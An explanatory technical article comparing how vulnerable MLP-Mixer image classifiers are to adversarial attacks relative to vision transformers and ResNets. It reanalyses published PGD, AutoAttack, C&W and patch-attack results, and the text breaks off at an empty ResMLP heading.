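# How vulnerable MLP-Mixers are to adversarial attack, compared with convolutional networks and vision transformers

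## What is an MLP-Mixer, and how is an image classifier attacked?

An MLP-Mixer, or Mixer, is a neural network for classifying images that consists almost entirely of multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are short stacks of matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues at Google Research introduced it in *MLP-Mixer* (2021) as an alternative to the two leading designs in computer vision at the time, the convolutional neural network (CNN) and the vision transformer (ViT). Their largest model, pretrained on 300 million images, correctly classified 87.94% of the validation images in ImageNet-1K, a benchmark with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. A ViT of the same scale reached 88.55%. With less pretraining data, the Mixer overfits and the gap widens.

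An adversarial attack makes a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers have known since 2013 that such changes fool neural networks, and from 2021 several groups tried the same attacks on Mixers. Whether Mixers are easier or harder to fool than convolutional networks or vision transformers depends partly on the kind of attack and partly on how researchers count successful attacks.

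### The Mixer layer

Mixer-B/16, for example, is the base-size model with 16-pixel patches. It cuts a 224 × 224 image with three colour values per pixel into 14 × 14 = 196 non-overlapping patches, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A single learned matrix, the same for every patch, turns those numbers into a vector of C features, known as channels, where C is also 768 in this model. The vectors form a table X with S = 196 rows, one per patch, and C = 768 columns, one per channel. The table has 150,528 entries, the same as the number of colour values in the image.

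Every layer takes such a table and returns another of the same shape, in two steps:

$$U_{*,i} = X_{*,i} + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)_{*,i}\big), \quad i = 1 \dots C$$

$$Y_{j,*} = U_{j,*} + W_4\,\sigma\big(W_3\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(U)_{j,*}\big), \quad j = 1 \dots S$$

The equation for U describes the token-mixing MLP ("token" is another word for a patch's vector). It works on one column at a time, which holds the values of a single channel at all 196 positions. The matrix W₁ maps those 196 numbers to 384, the smooth nonlinear function σ (GELU) acts on each of them, and W₂ maps the result back to 196. The equation for Y describes the channel-mixing MLP. It works on one row at a time, which holds all 768 channels of a single patch, and expands them to 3,072 numbers before mapping them back to 768.

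In both lines, LayerNorm rescales each row of the table to a common mean and spread. The leading X or U on the right-hand side is a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, so each MLP only has to compute a correction.

All 768 columns share W₁ and W₂, and all 196 rows share W₃ and W₄. Sharing across rows is ordinary, since a CNN also treats every position alike. Sharing across columns is rarer and saves a lot of memory. One token-mixing MLP in Mixer-B/16 has 2 × 196 × 384 = 150,528 weights (leaving out the small bias terms), and 768 separate copies would have about 116 million per layer, roughly twice as many as the whole network. Tolstikhin and colleagues tried separate copies on models pretrained on their 300-million-image collection and saw no noticeable improvement. The channel-mixing MLP is far larger, with about 4.7 million weights. Twelve such layers and the patch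 projection add up to the 59 million parameters that the paper reports. Token mixing accounts for only about 3% of a layer's weights, but it is the only part of the network that passes information between patches.

After the twelfth layer, the network averages the 196 rows into one vector, and a linear layer turns this vector into 1,000 class scores. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

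Because W₁ holds a separate weight for each position, a Mixer needs no extra signal to mark where a patch came from. Its design also does not assume that neighbouring patches are related. Tolstikhin and colleagues tested this by training a Mixer-B/16 and a ResNet-50 (a common CNN) on images all scrambled with the same permutation. When they shuffled the patches and the pixels inside each patch, the Mixer's accuracy did not change, while the ResNet's dropped significantly. When they shuffled pixels across the whole image, the Mixer's accuracy fell by about 45% and the ResNet's by about 75%.

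### ResMLP, the vision transformer and the ResNet

ResMLP appeared a few days after the Mixer and follows the same plan. Touvron, Bojanowski and Caron (2021), in *ResMLP*, replaced the two-layer token-mixing MLP with a single matrix A of size 196 × 196, which all channels share, and there is no nonlinearity inside this step. As the survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021) notes, ResMLP also drops layer normalization. In its place stands an operation, Aff, that multiplies each channel by one learned number and adds another:

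$$Z = X + \mathrm{Aff}\big((A\,\mathrm{Aff}(X)^\top)^\top\big), \qquad Y = Z + \mathrm{Aff}\big(C\,\mathrm{GELU}(B\,\mathrm{Aff}(Z))\big)$$

Here X has one column per patch (the transpose of the Mixer's table), and C is a weight matrix, not the number of channels. The simplification lowers accuracy only slightly. In a 12-layer ResMLP trained on ImageNet-1K alone, replacing A with a full MLP raised accuracy from 76.6% to 77.3% but took over 40% more computation. Removing the exchange between patches altogether cut accuracy to 56.5%. When Touvron and colleagues plotted the rows of A, many of the early layers resembled convolutions, with weights concentrated around each row's own patch, although the design did not require this.

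The vision transformer is the design from which both all-MLP networks borrow most. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into the same patches and alternated a channel-mixing MLP, of the same shape as the Mixer's, with self-attention. Self-attention computes three vectors for each patch: a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key and turns the results into weights that sum to one, and each patch then receives the correspondingly weighted average of all the values:

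$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(QK^\top/\sqrt{d}\big)\,V$$

where d is the length of a key. Information can reach any patch from any other in one layer, as in a Mixer. The difference lies in the mixing weights. A ViT computes them afresh from each image, whereas a Mixer applies the same W₁ and W₂ to every image. An attacker who alters a picture shown to a ViT therefore alters both the content that the layer mixes and the proportions in which it mixes it. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are the same at every position, so the ViT has to add a learned position embedding to each patch, and it reads its answer from an additional "class token" instead of an average. ViT-B/16 has 86 million parameters against the Mixer's 59 million.

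ResNet-50 is the usual representative of the CNNs. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it, along with the skip connections that the other three designs also use. It is built from blocks of the form y = F(x) + x, where F is three convolutions in sequence, sized 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 1 × 1. A 3 × 3 convolution computes each output from a small neighbourhood of the input and applies the same weights across the whole image. Information therefore takes many layers to travel between distant parts of the image, although the shrinking of the feature maps from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7 positions helps. A convolution uses the same weights at every position but different ones for different channels, whereas the Mixer's token-mixing MLP uses different weights for every position and the same ones for every channel. ResNet-50 also relies on batch normalization,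 which rescales each channel with statistics from a batch of training images.

### Adversarial examples as a maximization problem

Let x be an image, y its correct label, θ the weights of the network, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's confidence in y falls. An attacker looks for a change δ that makes the loss as large as possible while δ itself stays small:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

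The image x + δ is an adversarial example if the network misclassifies it. ε is the perturbation budget, and the subscript p specifies the norm that measures the size of δ. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so a budget of 1/255 allows every value in the image to change by one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, which lets an attacker make large changes to a few pixels and none to the rest. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 colour values, so the l2 norm of a perturbation can be up to √150,528, or about 388, times its l-infinity norm. Changing every colour value by 1/255 gives an l2 norm of 388/255, or about 1.5.

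Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this maximization as a common framework for attack and defence, with a general set of allowed changes in place of the norm bound. Adversarial training adjusts the weights to keep the maximum low. The maximization can't be solved exactly for a large network, so every attack approximates it. When an attack fails, a better one might still find an adversarial example, so accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed changes.

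*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes have an effect. Suppose a score is the dot product of an image with a weight vector that has n entries of average magnitude m. Changing every input by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even when ε is fixed. With 150,528 inputs and ε = 1/255, the score rises by about 590 times the average weight magnitude. The paper argues that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

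A threat model specifies the budget, the norm, and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and instead queries the model or reuses adversarial examples made for another model. Comparisons of Mixers with other networks mostly use untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong label.

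### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear argument, takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient shows which direction of change in each colour value raises the loss, and FGSM moves every value by the full budget in that direction. Any value that leaves the valid pixel range must then be brought back into it, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. FGSM is exact for a linear two-class model but crude for a deep network, where the gradient may change along the way. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that works.

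Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection Π pulls the image back into the allowed set. Under the l-infinity norm, it clips each colour value, so with a budget of 3/255, a value that started at 120 stays between 117 and 123. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their experiments covered handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so applying the conjecture to ImageNet models is an extrapolation.

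Two comparisons that include Mixers rely on PGD. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) ran it for 20 steps in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, and Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) ran it for 40 in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*.

Other attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model. The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, minimizes the size of the perturbation together with a term that penalizes the correct label. DeepFool approximates the classifier by a linear one, steps to the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Both succeed on nearly every image, so Benz and colleagues report the l2 length of the change. A larger length means a more robust model.

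AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, a method that searches for minimal perturbations, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and not its gradients. An image counts as correctly classified under attack only if all four fail on it. Square Attack can expose models that seem robust to PGD only because their gradients are uninformative.

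Query attacks don't need access to the model's gradients. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it gradually towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The Bandits attack estimates the gradient from the model's responses, and saves queries by using the similarity between successive gradients and neighbouring pixels. Benz and colleagues allowed it 10,000 queries per image and a perturbation with an l2 length of up to 5, the same length as changing every colour value by about 3.3/255.

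In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a source model and applies it to the target. This can work because different networks often misclassify the same adversarial examples. Benz and colleagues used a seven-step version of FGSM for their transfer attacks. Shao and colleagues took a single step because earlier work had found that one-step examples transfer better.

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single δ, computed once, that is meant to fool the model on most images. The attacker does not need to see an image before attacking it, which makes UAPs the most convenient attack to use outside a laboratory. UAPs are also much harder to find, since one pattern has to work on thousands of images. The perturbation budget is therefore usually larger.

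### Counting successes

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the same share after the attack. Benz and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the complement of robust accuracy, which is the share of attacked images whose predicted label differs from the true one. An image that the model got wrong before the attack therefore counts as a success. On their test images, the large Mixer (L/16) had a clean accuracy of 80.0% and ResNet-50 had 93.0%, so the models' success rates start at 20.0% and 7.0% before any attack.

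The share of initially correct images that the attack overturns is (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy, provided that the attack never corrects a mistake. This share can differ between models with the same success rate. Suppose an attack reduces both of these models to a robust accuracy of 50%. Its success rate is 50% against each, but it has overturned 37.5% of the Mixer's correct answers and 46% of the ResNet's, so the Mixer is more robust as measured by the share overturned.

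Sample size is a smaller concern. Shao and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the entire ImageNet validation set but robust accuracy on only 1,000 images. A percentage from 1,000 images has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is more robust.

### How large the budgets are

Benz and colleagues write their budgets as fractions of 255, while Shao and colleagues use decimals on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.001 equals 0.255/255. The table puts both on the same scale and compares them with 4/255, the usual l-infinity budget for testing adversarially trained ImageNet models.

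| Study and attack | Budget as written | In units of 1/255 | Relative to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benz and colleagues, FGSM and PGD | 0.1/255 to 3/255 | 0.1 to 3 | 2.5% to 75% |
| Shao and colleagues, PGD and AutoAttack | 0.001 | 0.255 | 6% |
| | 0.003 | 0.765 | 19% |
| | 0.005 | 1.275 | 32% |
| | 0.01 | 2.55 | 64% |
| Benz and colleagues, UAPs | 10/255 | 10 | 2.5 times |
| Benz and colleagues, transfer attacks | 16 | 16 | 4 times |
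| Shao and colleagues, transfer attacks | up to 0.1 | up to 25.5 | up to 6.4 times |

The white-box budgets are below 4/255, except for the UAPs and a side experiment on the frequency content of perturbations, in which Shao and colleagues ran PGD at up to 0.1 (25.5/255). The budgets are this small because the networks had no adversarial training, and attacks at the upper end of the range defeat nearly all of them on nearly every image. Shao and colleagues found robust accuracy close to zero for every model at 0.01. Differences between architectures become visible only at smaller budgets, so a statement such as "ViTs are more robust than CNNs" describes how the models behave on images very close to the original.

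Some of the budgets are smaller than an ordinary image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that 8-bit images discard all information below 1/255 of the range. Saving an altered picture in that format would round away any change of less than half that size, including every change at budgets of 0.1/255, 0.255/255 and 0.3/255. Results at those budgets measure how sensitive a network is to its numerical input, and an attacker who can only submit image files could not reproduce them.

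## Are Mixers easier to fool when the attacker has the full model?

Mixers are no easier to fool than convolutional networks when the attacker has the weights. If the attacker may change every pixel slightly, a Mixer withstands a somewhat larger change than a ResNet of similar accuracy. This advantage is small in absolute terms, and it disappears when each pixel may change by about 3/255 of its range. The comparison with vision transformers is less clear, because the order varies with the attack and with which ViT is tested. Most of the evidence comes from Benz and colleagues, who compared ten networks, and Shao and colleagues, who compared twenty.

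### Ten networks on the NeurIPS 2017 images

Benz and colleagues attacked ready-made networks. These included two versions of each ViT, one pretrained on ImageNet-21K (about 14 million images) and one trained only on ImageNet-1K. They also included two versions each of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, one trained only on ImageNet-1K and one (SWSL) pretrained on about 940 million hashtagged photographs. The two Mixers were trained only on ImageNet-1K. The images came from an adversarial-attack competition at the 2017 NeurIPS conference. The set has 1,000 images in 430 classes, according to an earlier workshop version of the study, *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, by Benz, Zhang and colleagues.

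The attack success rate (ASR) in this study counts images that the model misclassifies even without an attack, so the last two columns of the table give the share of correctly classified images that PGD causes the model to misclassify. For ResNet-50 at 0.1/255, this share is (35.8 − 7.0) / 93.0 = 31.0%, where 7.0 is the clean error and 93.0 is the clean accuracy. All figures are percentages, and clean accuracy is measured on the competition images.

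| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD ASR, 0.1/255 | PGD ASR, 0.3/255 | PGD ASR, 1/255 | FGSM ASR, 3/255 | Overturned by PGD, 0.1/255 | Overturned by PGD, 0.3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 90.7 | 22.6 | 63.6 | 97.5 | 79.7 | 14.7 | 59.9 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 89.3 | 22.8 | 60.1 | 95.8 | 67.3 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K | 85.6 | 29.2 | 68.3 | 96.8 | 91.0 | 17.3 | 63.0 |
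| ViT-L/16, ImageNet-1K | 79.2 | 44.9 | 77.0 | 97.1 | 78.8 | 30.4 | 71.0 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 86.2 | 29.5 | 63.4 | 96.2 | 78.0 | 18.2 | 57.5 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 80.0 | 41.1 | 67.3 | 92.1 | 67.4 | 26.4 | 59.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 83.7 | 46.1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 98.2 | 35.6 | 88.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.0 | 35.8 | 86.3 | 99.5 | 93.9 | 31.0 | 85.3 |
| ResNet-18, SWSL | 90.4 | 47.9 | 93.7 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 42.4 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 96.3 | 39.4 | 90.2 | 98.4 | 87.5 | 37.1 | 89.8 |

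At a perturbation budget of 0.3/255, PGD overturns 85% to 93% of the ResNets' correct answers, but only 55% to 71% of the ViTs' and Mixers'. The two Mixers, at 57.5% and 59.1%, are close to the pretrained ViTs. By interpolation, PGD needs a budget of roughly 0.2/255 to overturn 57.5% of ResNet-50's correct answers, compared with 0.3/255 for Mixer-B/16. The Mixer withstands about one and a half times the perturbation, but the difference is only about a tenth of one brightness step.

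At a perturbation budget of 1/255, PGD succeeds on 92% to 100% of images, depending on the network. Mixer-L/16 has the lowest success rate (92.1%), but that includes the fifth of images it misclassified before the attack. PGD overturns 90% of its correct answers.

#### The smallest budget

Benz and colleagues wrote that, as an exception to their general finding, ViTs and Mixers can be less robust than CNNs when the perturbation is very small. Their example was Mixer-L/16 at 0.1/255, and the raw attack success rates support it, at 41.1% for the Mixer against 35.8% for ResNet-50. The workshop version similarly said the Mixers were as vulnerable as CNNs at that budget.

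Most of that gap comes from errors on clean images, where the large Mixer misclassifies 20.0% and ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.0%. Among images that the networks classify correctly without an attack, PGD causes errors on 26.4% for the large Mixer and 31.0% for ResNet-50, so the order reverses. FGSM with the same perturbation budget causes errors on 20.9% and 22.0%, respectively. The base-size Mixer is much more robust than ResNet-50 under PGD, with an error rate of 18.2%.

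The correction judges each network on a different set of images, and a less accurate network probably keeps the easier ones. Mixer-L/16 classifies 800 of the 1,000 images correctly and ResNet-50 classifies 930. Suppose that ResNet-50 gets all of the Mixer's 800 right, and that PGD overturns its answer on every one of the other 130. PGD overturns 288 of ResNet-50's correct answers in total, so 158 of them would be among the shared 800. That is about 20%, which is below the Mixer's 26.4%. This is an extreme case, but it means that the published totals aren't enough to tell which of these two networks is easier to fool at 0.1/255. That would require results on the images that both classify correctly. The base-size Mixer is harder to fool than ResNet-50 even under the same pessimistic assumption (18.2% against at least 25.5%).

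#### One step against many

At a budget of 3/255, PGD has a success rate of 99.4% against Mixer-L/16 and 100% against ResNet-50, so adversarial examples exist for almost every image. FGSM makes the Mixer look much more robust, with success rates of 67.4% and 93.9% respectively, because its single step misses many of the Mixer's adversarial examples. These FGSM rates depend more on how quickly the gradient changes around an image than on how close the nearest adversarial example is.

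### Three networks of equal accuracy

Accuracy and architecture vary together in the table, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The best matched networks in the study are ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1K alone (76.7% accuracy on the ImageNet validation set), Mixer-B/16 (76.5%) and ResNet-50 (76.1%), none of which had extra pretraining data.

| | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K | Mixer-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
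|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ImageNet validation set | 76.7% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| Clean accuracy, competition images | 85.6% | 86.2% | 93.0% |
| PGD ASR, 0.3/255 | 68.3% | 63.4% | 86.3% |
| Overturned by PGD, 0.1/255 | 17.3% | 18.2% | 31.0% |
| Overturned by PGD, 0.3/255 | 63.0% | 57.5% | 85.3% |
| Overturned by PGD, 0.5/255 | 84.9% | 79.1% | 97.7% |
| C&W, l2 length (longer is more robust) | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.371 |
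| DeepFool, l2 length (longer is more robust) | 0.308 | 0.339 | 0.287 |

Under PGD, the Mixer is about as robust as the ViT at 0.1/255 and slightly more robust at 0.3/255 and 0.5/255. Its lead of about five points at 0.3/255 is a little over two standard errors, so it might not appear on another thousand images. The ResNet is much less robust than both at all three budgets.

The C&W lengths put the ViT first, with the Mixer barely ahead of the ResNet, whereas DeepFool, like PGD, puts the Mixer first. Neither attack is sure to find the shortest perturbation that changes the label. Since any successful perturbation is at least as long as the shortest one, the shorter of two average lengths is the better estimate. DeepFool found shorter perturbations than C&W on eight of the ten networks, including all three in this comparison, and on the SWSL ResNets its perturbations were less than half as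 long. The near-tie between the Mixer and the ResNet under C&W probably reflects a search that stopped too early.

Benz and colleagues don't state whether the average lengths include images that the network misclassified before the attack, which need no perturbation and would count as zero. If they do, the averages understate the distance for less accurate networks. Dividing the DeepFool lengths by clean accuracy would give 0.360 for the ViT, 0.393 for the Mixer and 0.309 for the ResNet, which keeps the networks in the same order and widens the gap between the Mixer and the ResNet. All of these distances are tiny. Changing every colour value by about 0.22/255 gives an l2 length of 0.339.

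The three networks are less closely matched on the competition images than on the validation set. All four ResNets score 14 to 17 points higher on the competition images, while the ViTs and Mixers gain only 6 to 10 points. The competition images seem especially easy for CNNs, but this probably doesn't explain the ResNets' poor robustness, since easier images should, if anything, be harder to attack.

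Benz and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger test. They ran PGD at 0.3/255 on the full ImageNet validation set, which has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, and compared robust accuracy class by class. The ViTs and Mixers were more robust than the CNNs on more than 945 classes, and their per-class results were more similar to each other than to those of the ResNets. Robustness also varied widely between classes within a single network. ViT-L/16 failed on every attacked image of a "screen" and on none of a "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid. An average over a thousand images can therefore depend on which classes they come from.

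### Twenty networks under PGD and AutoAttack

Shao and colleagues also used published weights, arguing that a single training recipe could favour some networks. Their Mixer-B/16 and CNNs were trained only on ImageNet-1K, except for two ResNets with large-scale pretraining. The standard ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so DeiT, a version of ViT trained only on ImageNet-1K, is a closer match for the Mixer in training data. The two studies also report different clean accuracies for networks of the same name (73.8% for Mixer-B/16 in this study and 76.5% in the other), so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

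The table gives the robust accuracy (%) of selected networks under PGD and AutoAttack. ViT-SAM is a ViT trained on ImageNet-1K with sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks weights whose neighbours also have low loss. ConvNeXt-S is a 2022 CNN with several design choices taken from transformers, and ResNet50-32x4d is a ResNet-50 variant with grouped convolutions.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.255/255 | PGD, 0.765/255 | PGD, 2.55/255 | AutoAttack, 0.255/255 | AutoAttack, 0.765/255 | AutoAttack, 2.55/255 |
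|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 1.0 | 48.1 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 48.9 | 14.6 | 0.9 | 39.8 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| ViT-SAM-B/16 | 76.7 | 63.4 | 37.0 | 3.8 | 59.8 | 26.0 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 77.7 | 48.9 | 17.6 | 1.1 | 30.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 81.3 | 46.6 | 14.3 | 0.9 | 20.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 41.9 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 34.5 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 42.4 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
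| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 28.2 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

At the largest budget, 2.55/255, no network keeps more than 3.8% under PGD or 0.1% under AutoAttack. Mixer-B/16 keeps 0.4% and 0.0%.

At 0.255/255, the Mixer is clearly more robust than the older CNNs. Its lead over ResNet50-32x4d is 14 points under PGD and 21 under AutoAttack. The Mixer and ConvNeXt-S are nearly equal under PGD (41.9% and 42.4%), but under AutoAttack the Mixer keeps more than twice as much accuracy (34.5% and 15.9%).

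The same happens with the DeiTs. DeiT-S leads the Mixer by 7.0 points under PGD but trails it by 4.3 under AutoAttack. DeiT-B, which has the same depth and width as Mixer-B/16, goes from 4.7 points ahead to 14.1 behind. Clean accuracy doesn't account for the AutoAttack ranking, which stays the same when robust accuracy is divided by clean accuracy. This ratio, approximately the share of correct answers that survive the attack, is 53% for ViT-B/16, 47% for the Mixer, 39% for DeiT-S, 19% for ConvNeXt-S and 17% for ResNet50-32x4d.

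#### Why AutoAttack changes the order

PGD gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and that bound can be looser for some networks than for others. At 0.255/255, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy by 7.4 points for the Mixer, 9.1 for ViT-B/16, 18.7 for DeiT-S, 26.2 for DeiT-B and 26.5 for ConvNeXt-S. For the last three, PGD missed adversarial examples on about a fifth to a quarter of all test images. When the two attacks disagree, the lower AutoAttack figure is therefore more reliable.

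PGD can miss examples because of the loss that it maximizes. The usual choice is cross-entropy, and its gradient with respect to the score of class j is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbb{1}[j = y]$$

where p_j is the probability that the network assigns to class j, and the last term is 1 for the correct class y and 0 for the others. When the network is almost certain of the correct answer, all of these numbers are close to zero and rounding can corrupt the direction of the step. The gradient also pushes up every wrong class in proportion to its current probability, although the attack needs only one of them to overtake the correct class.

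Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack partly to avoid such problems. One of its two versions of PGD uses cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Dividing by this gap cancels the overall scale of the scores, so a very confident network doesn't shrink the gradient. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein also run ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts when they compare it with their own version, which is considerably more computation than the 40 steps that Shao and colleagues used.

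Shao and colleagues report only the combined result of AutoAttack's four attacks, so it's unclear which one did the additional damage to DeiT and ConvNeXt, and whether the cause was the loss, the step sizes or something else. They did check whether PGD had enough steps, by plotting the loss and robust accuracy of ViT-S/16 and ResNet18 against the number of steps. The ViT's loss levelled off at a much lower value than the ResNet's, and they concluded that poor optimization doesn't explain the ViT's advantage. But PGD can converge without finding every adversarial example, and AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of ViT-S/16 by another 7 points and that of ResNet18 by another 11.

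#### Which ViT?

Shao and colleagues conclude that ViTs are more robust than the Mixer, which is true of the ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K but not of ViTs in general. Their tables include ten ViTs with 16-pixel patches and no convolutional parts, counting the DeiTs and the DeiTs distilled from a CNN teacher. Under PGD at 0.255/255, eight of the ten are more robust than Mixer-B/16. Under AutoAttack, six are more robust and four are less robust. Their robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 20.4% for DeiT-B to 59.8% for ViT-SAM-B/16, compared with 34.5% for the Mixer.

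Those 39 points separate networks with the same basic design. ViT-B/16, the ViT-SAM and DeiT-B have the same number of layers and channels, and differ mainly in how they were trained. The Mixer and ViT-B/16 differ by only 5.3 points. Both this study and that of Benz and colleagues compare finished models, so they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Benchmarks such as *RobustART* (2021) are designed to avoid this problem by training different architectures in the same way.

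Sampling error also matters for the close comparisons. The standard error of the Mixer's 34.5% is √(0.345 × 0.655 / 1,000), or 1.5 points. If the samples were independent, the standard error of a difference between two networks would be about 2.1 points. The Mixer's deficit of 5.3 points to ViT-B/16 would then be about 2.5 standard errors, its lead of 4.3 points over DeiT-S about 2, and its lead of 21.3 points over ResNet50-32x4d more than 10. Testing every network on the same images would reduce the error somewhat. These calculations don't include variation between training runs, because the study has only one set of weights per network.

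#### A mislabelled row

One of the paper's tables is misleading about the Mixer. It mainly reports PGD attacks filtered by frequency, but its "full-pass" column should match ordinary PGD. The column does match for the ViTs and ResNets, but for Mixer-B/16 it contains the AutoAttack results (34.5, 3.8, 0.0 and 0.0). ConvNeXt-S has the same problem.

Comparing rows in that column would put the Mixer 14.4 points behind ViT-B/16 at 0.255/255, but the gap is 7.0 points under PGD and 5.3 under AutoAttack. The Mixer's lead over ResNet50-32x4d would look like 6.3 points instead of 13.7 or 21.3. The paper's first version came out in March 2021, before Mixer or ConvNeXt existed, so Shao and colleagues must have added both networks in a revision, which may be how the rows got mixed up.

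### Attacks on a few patches

The attacks above spread a tiny change over the whole image. Other white-box attacks change only a small area, but may change it a lot. These attacks are a natural test for Mixers and ViTs, which divide the image into patches.

In *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021) attacked 300 ImageNet images. They measured the gradient of the loss within each 16 × 16 patch, picked the patches where it was largest, and repeatedly changed those patches to raise the loss. In one version, the attacker could change a single patch without limit. In another, the attacker could change 256 individual pixels anywhere in the image, as many as one patch contains. A third allowed small changes to five patches. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent.

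| Network | Clean accuracy | One patch, no limit | 256 separate pixels | Five patches, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (224-pixel input) | 88.7 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 15.3 |
| DeiT | 85.7 | 17.3 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Mixer | 83.7 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.4 | 19.9 | 14.0 | 31.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 85.7 | 49.5 | 23.6 | 32.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 87.0 | 26.6 | 1.3 | 11.6 |

With one unrestricted patch, the Mixer keeps more accuracy than the ViT, the DeiT and ResNet-50. Its lead over ResNet-50 is 7 points, only about two standard errors, since the standard error with 300 images is up to 2.9 points. With small changes to five patches, the Mixer is the weakest network in the table, and ResNet-50 keeps five times as much accuracy. Joshi and colleagues conclude that Mixers consistently do better than transformers against such attacks, but their five-patch results contradict this. The choice of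 CNN matters as much as the choice of architecture, since ResNet-101 keeps 30 points more accuracy than ResNet-50 against a single patch.

The size of the "small" changes is also uncertain. Joshi and colleagues give the limit as eight grey levels in their set-up but as one in their results. Their attack changes only five patches, or 2.6% of the image, yet it reduces the Mixer's accuracy to 6.0%. When Benz and colleagues let PGD change the entire image by up to one grey level (1/255), Mixer-B/16 kept 3.8% accuracy. The two studies used different images and weights, but changing five patches should do much less damage than changing all 196 with the same limit, so the limit Joshi and colleagues actually used may have been higher than one grey level.

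*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) also found that ViTs are vulnerable to a single unrestricted patch. Such a patch fooled a base-size Mixer on 31.4% of images, a rate comparable to that of ResNets and lower than that of the ViTs. The rate for DeiT-small was 61.5%, falling to 47.9% when the adversarial patch didn't line up with the network's grid. The paper uses as a kind of control the Mixer, which divides images the same way as a ViT but has no self-attention. The Mixer's lower rate suggests that the ViTs' weakness comes from attention, which a single patch can draw towards itself.

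The differences in success rate disappear with larger patches. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) includes a white-box patch attack as a baseline, tested on 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly. Its untargeted patches covered on average 10.0% of the image for ResNet-152, 13.8% for ViT-B/16 and 14.8% for Mixer-B/16. They fooled all three networks on every image, as did targeted patches, which had to produce a particular wrong label.

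### ResMLP

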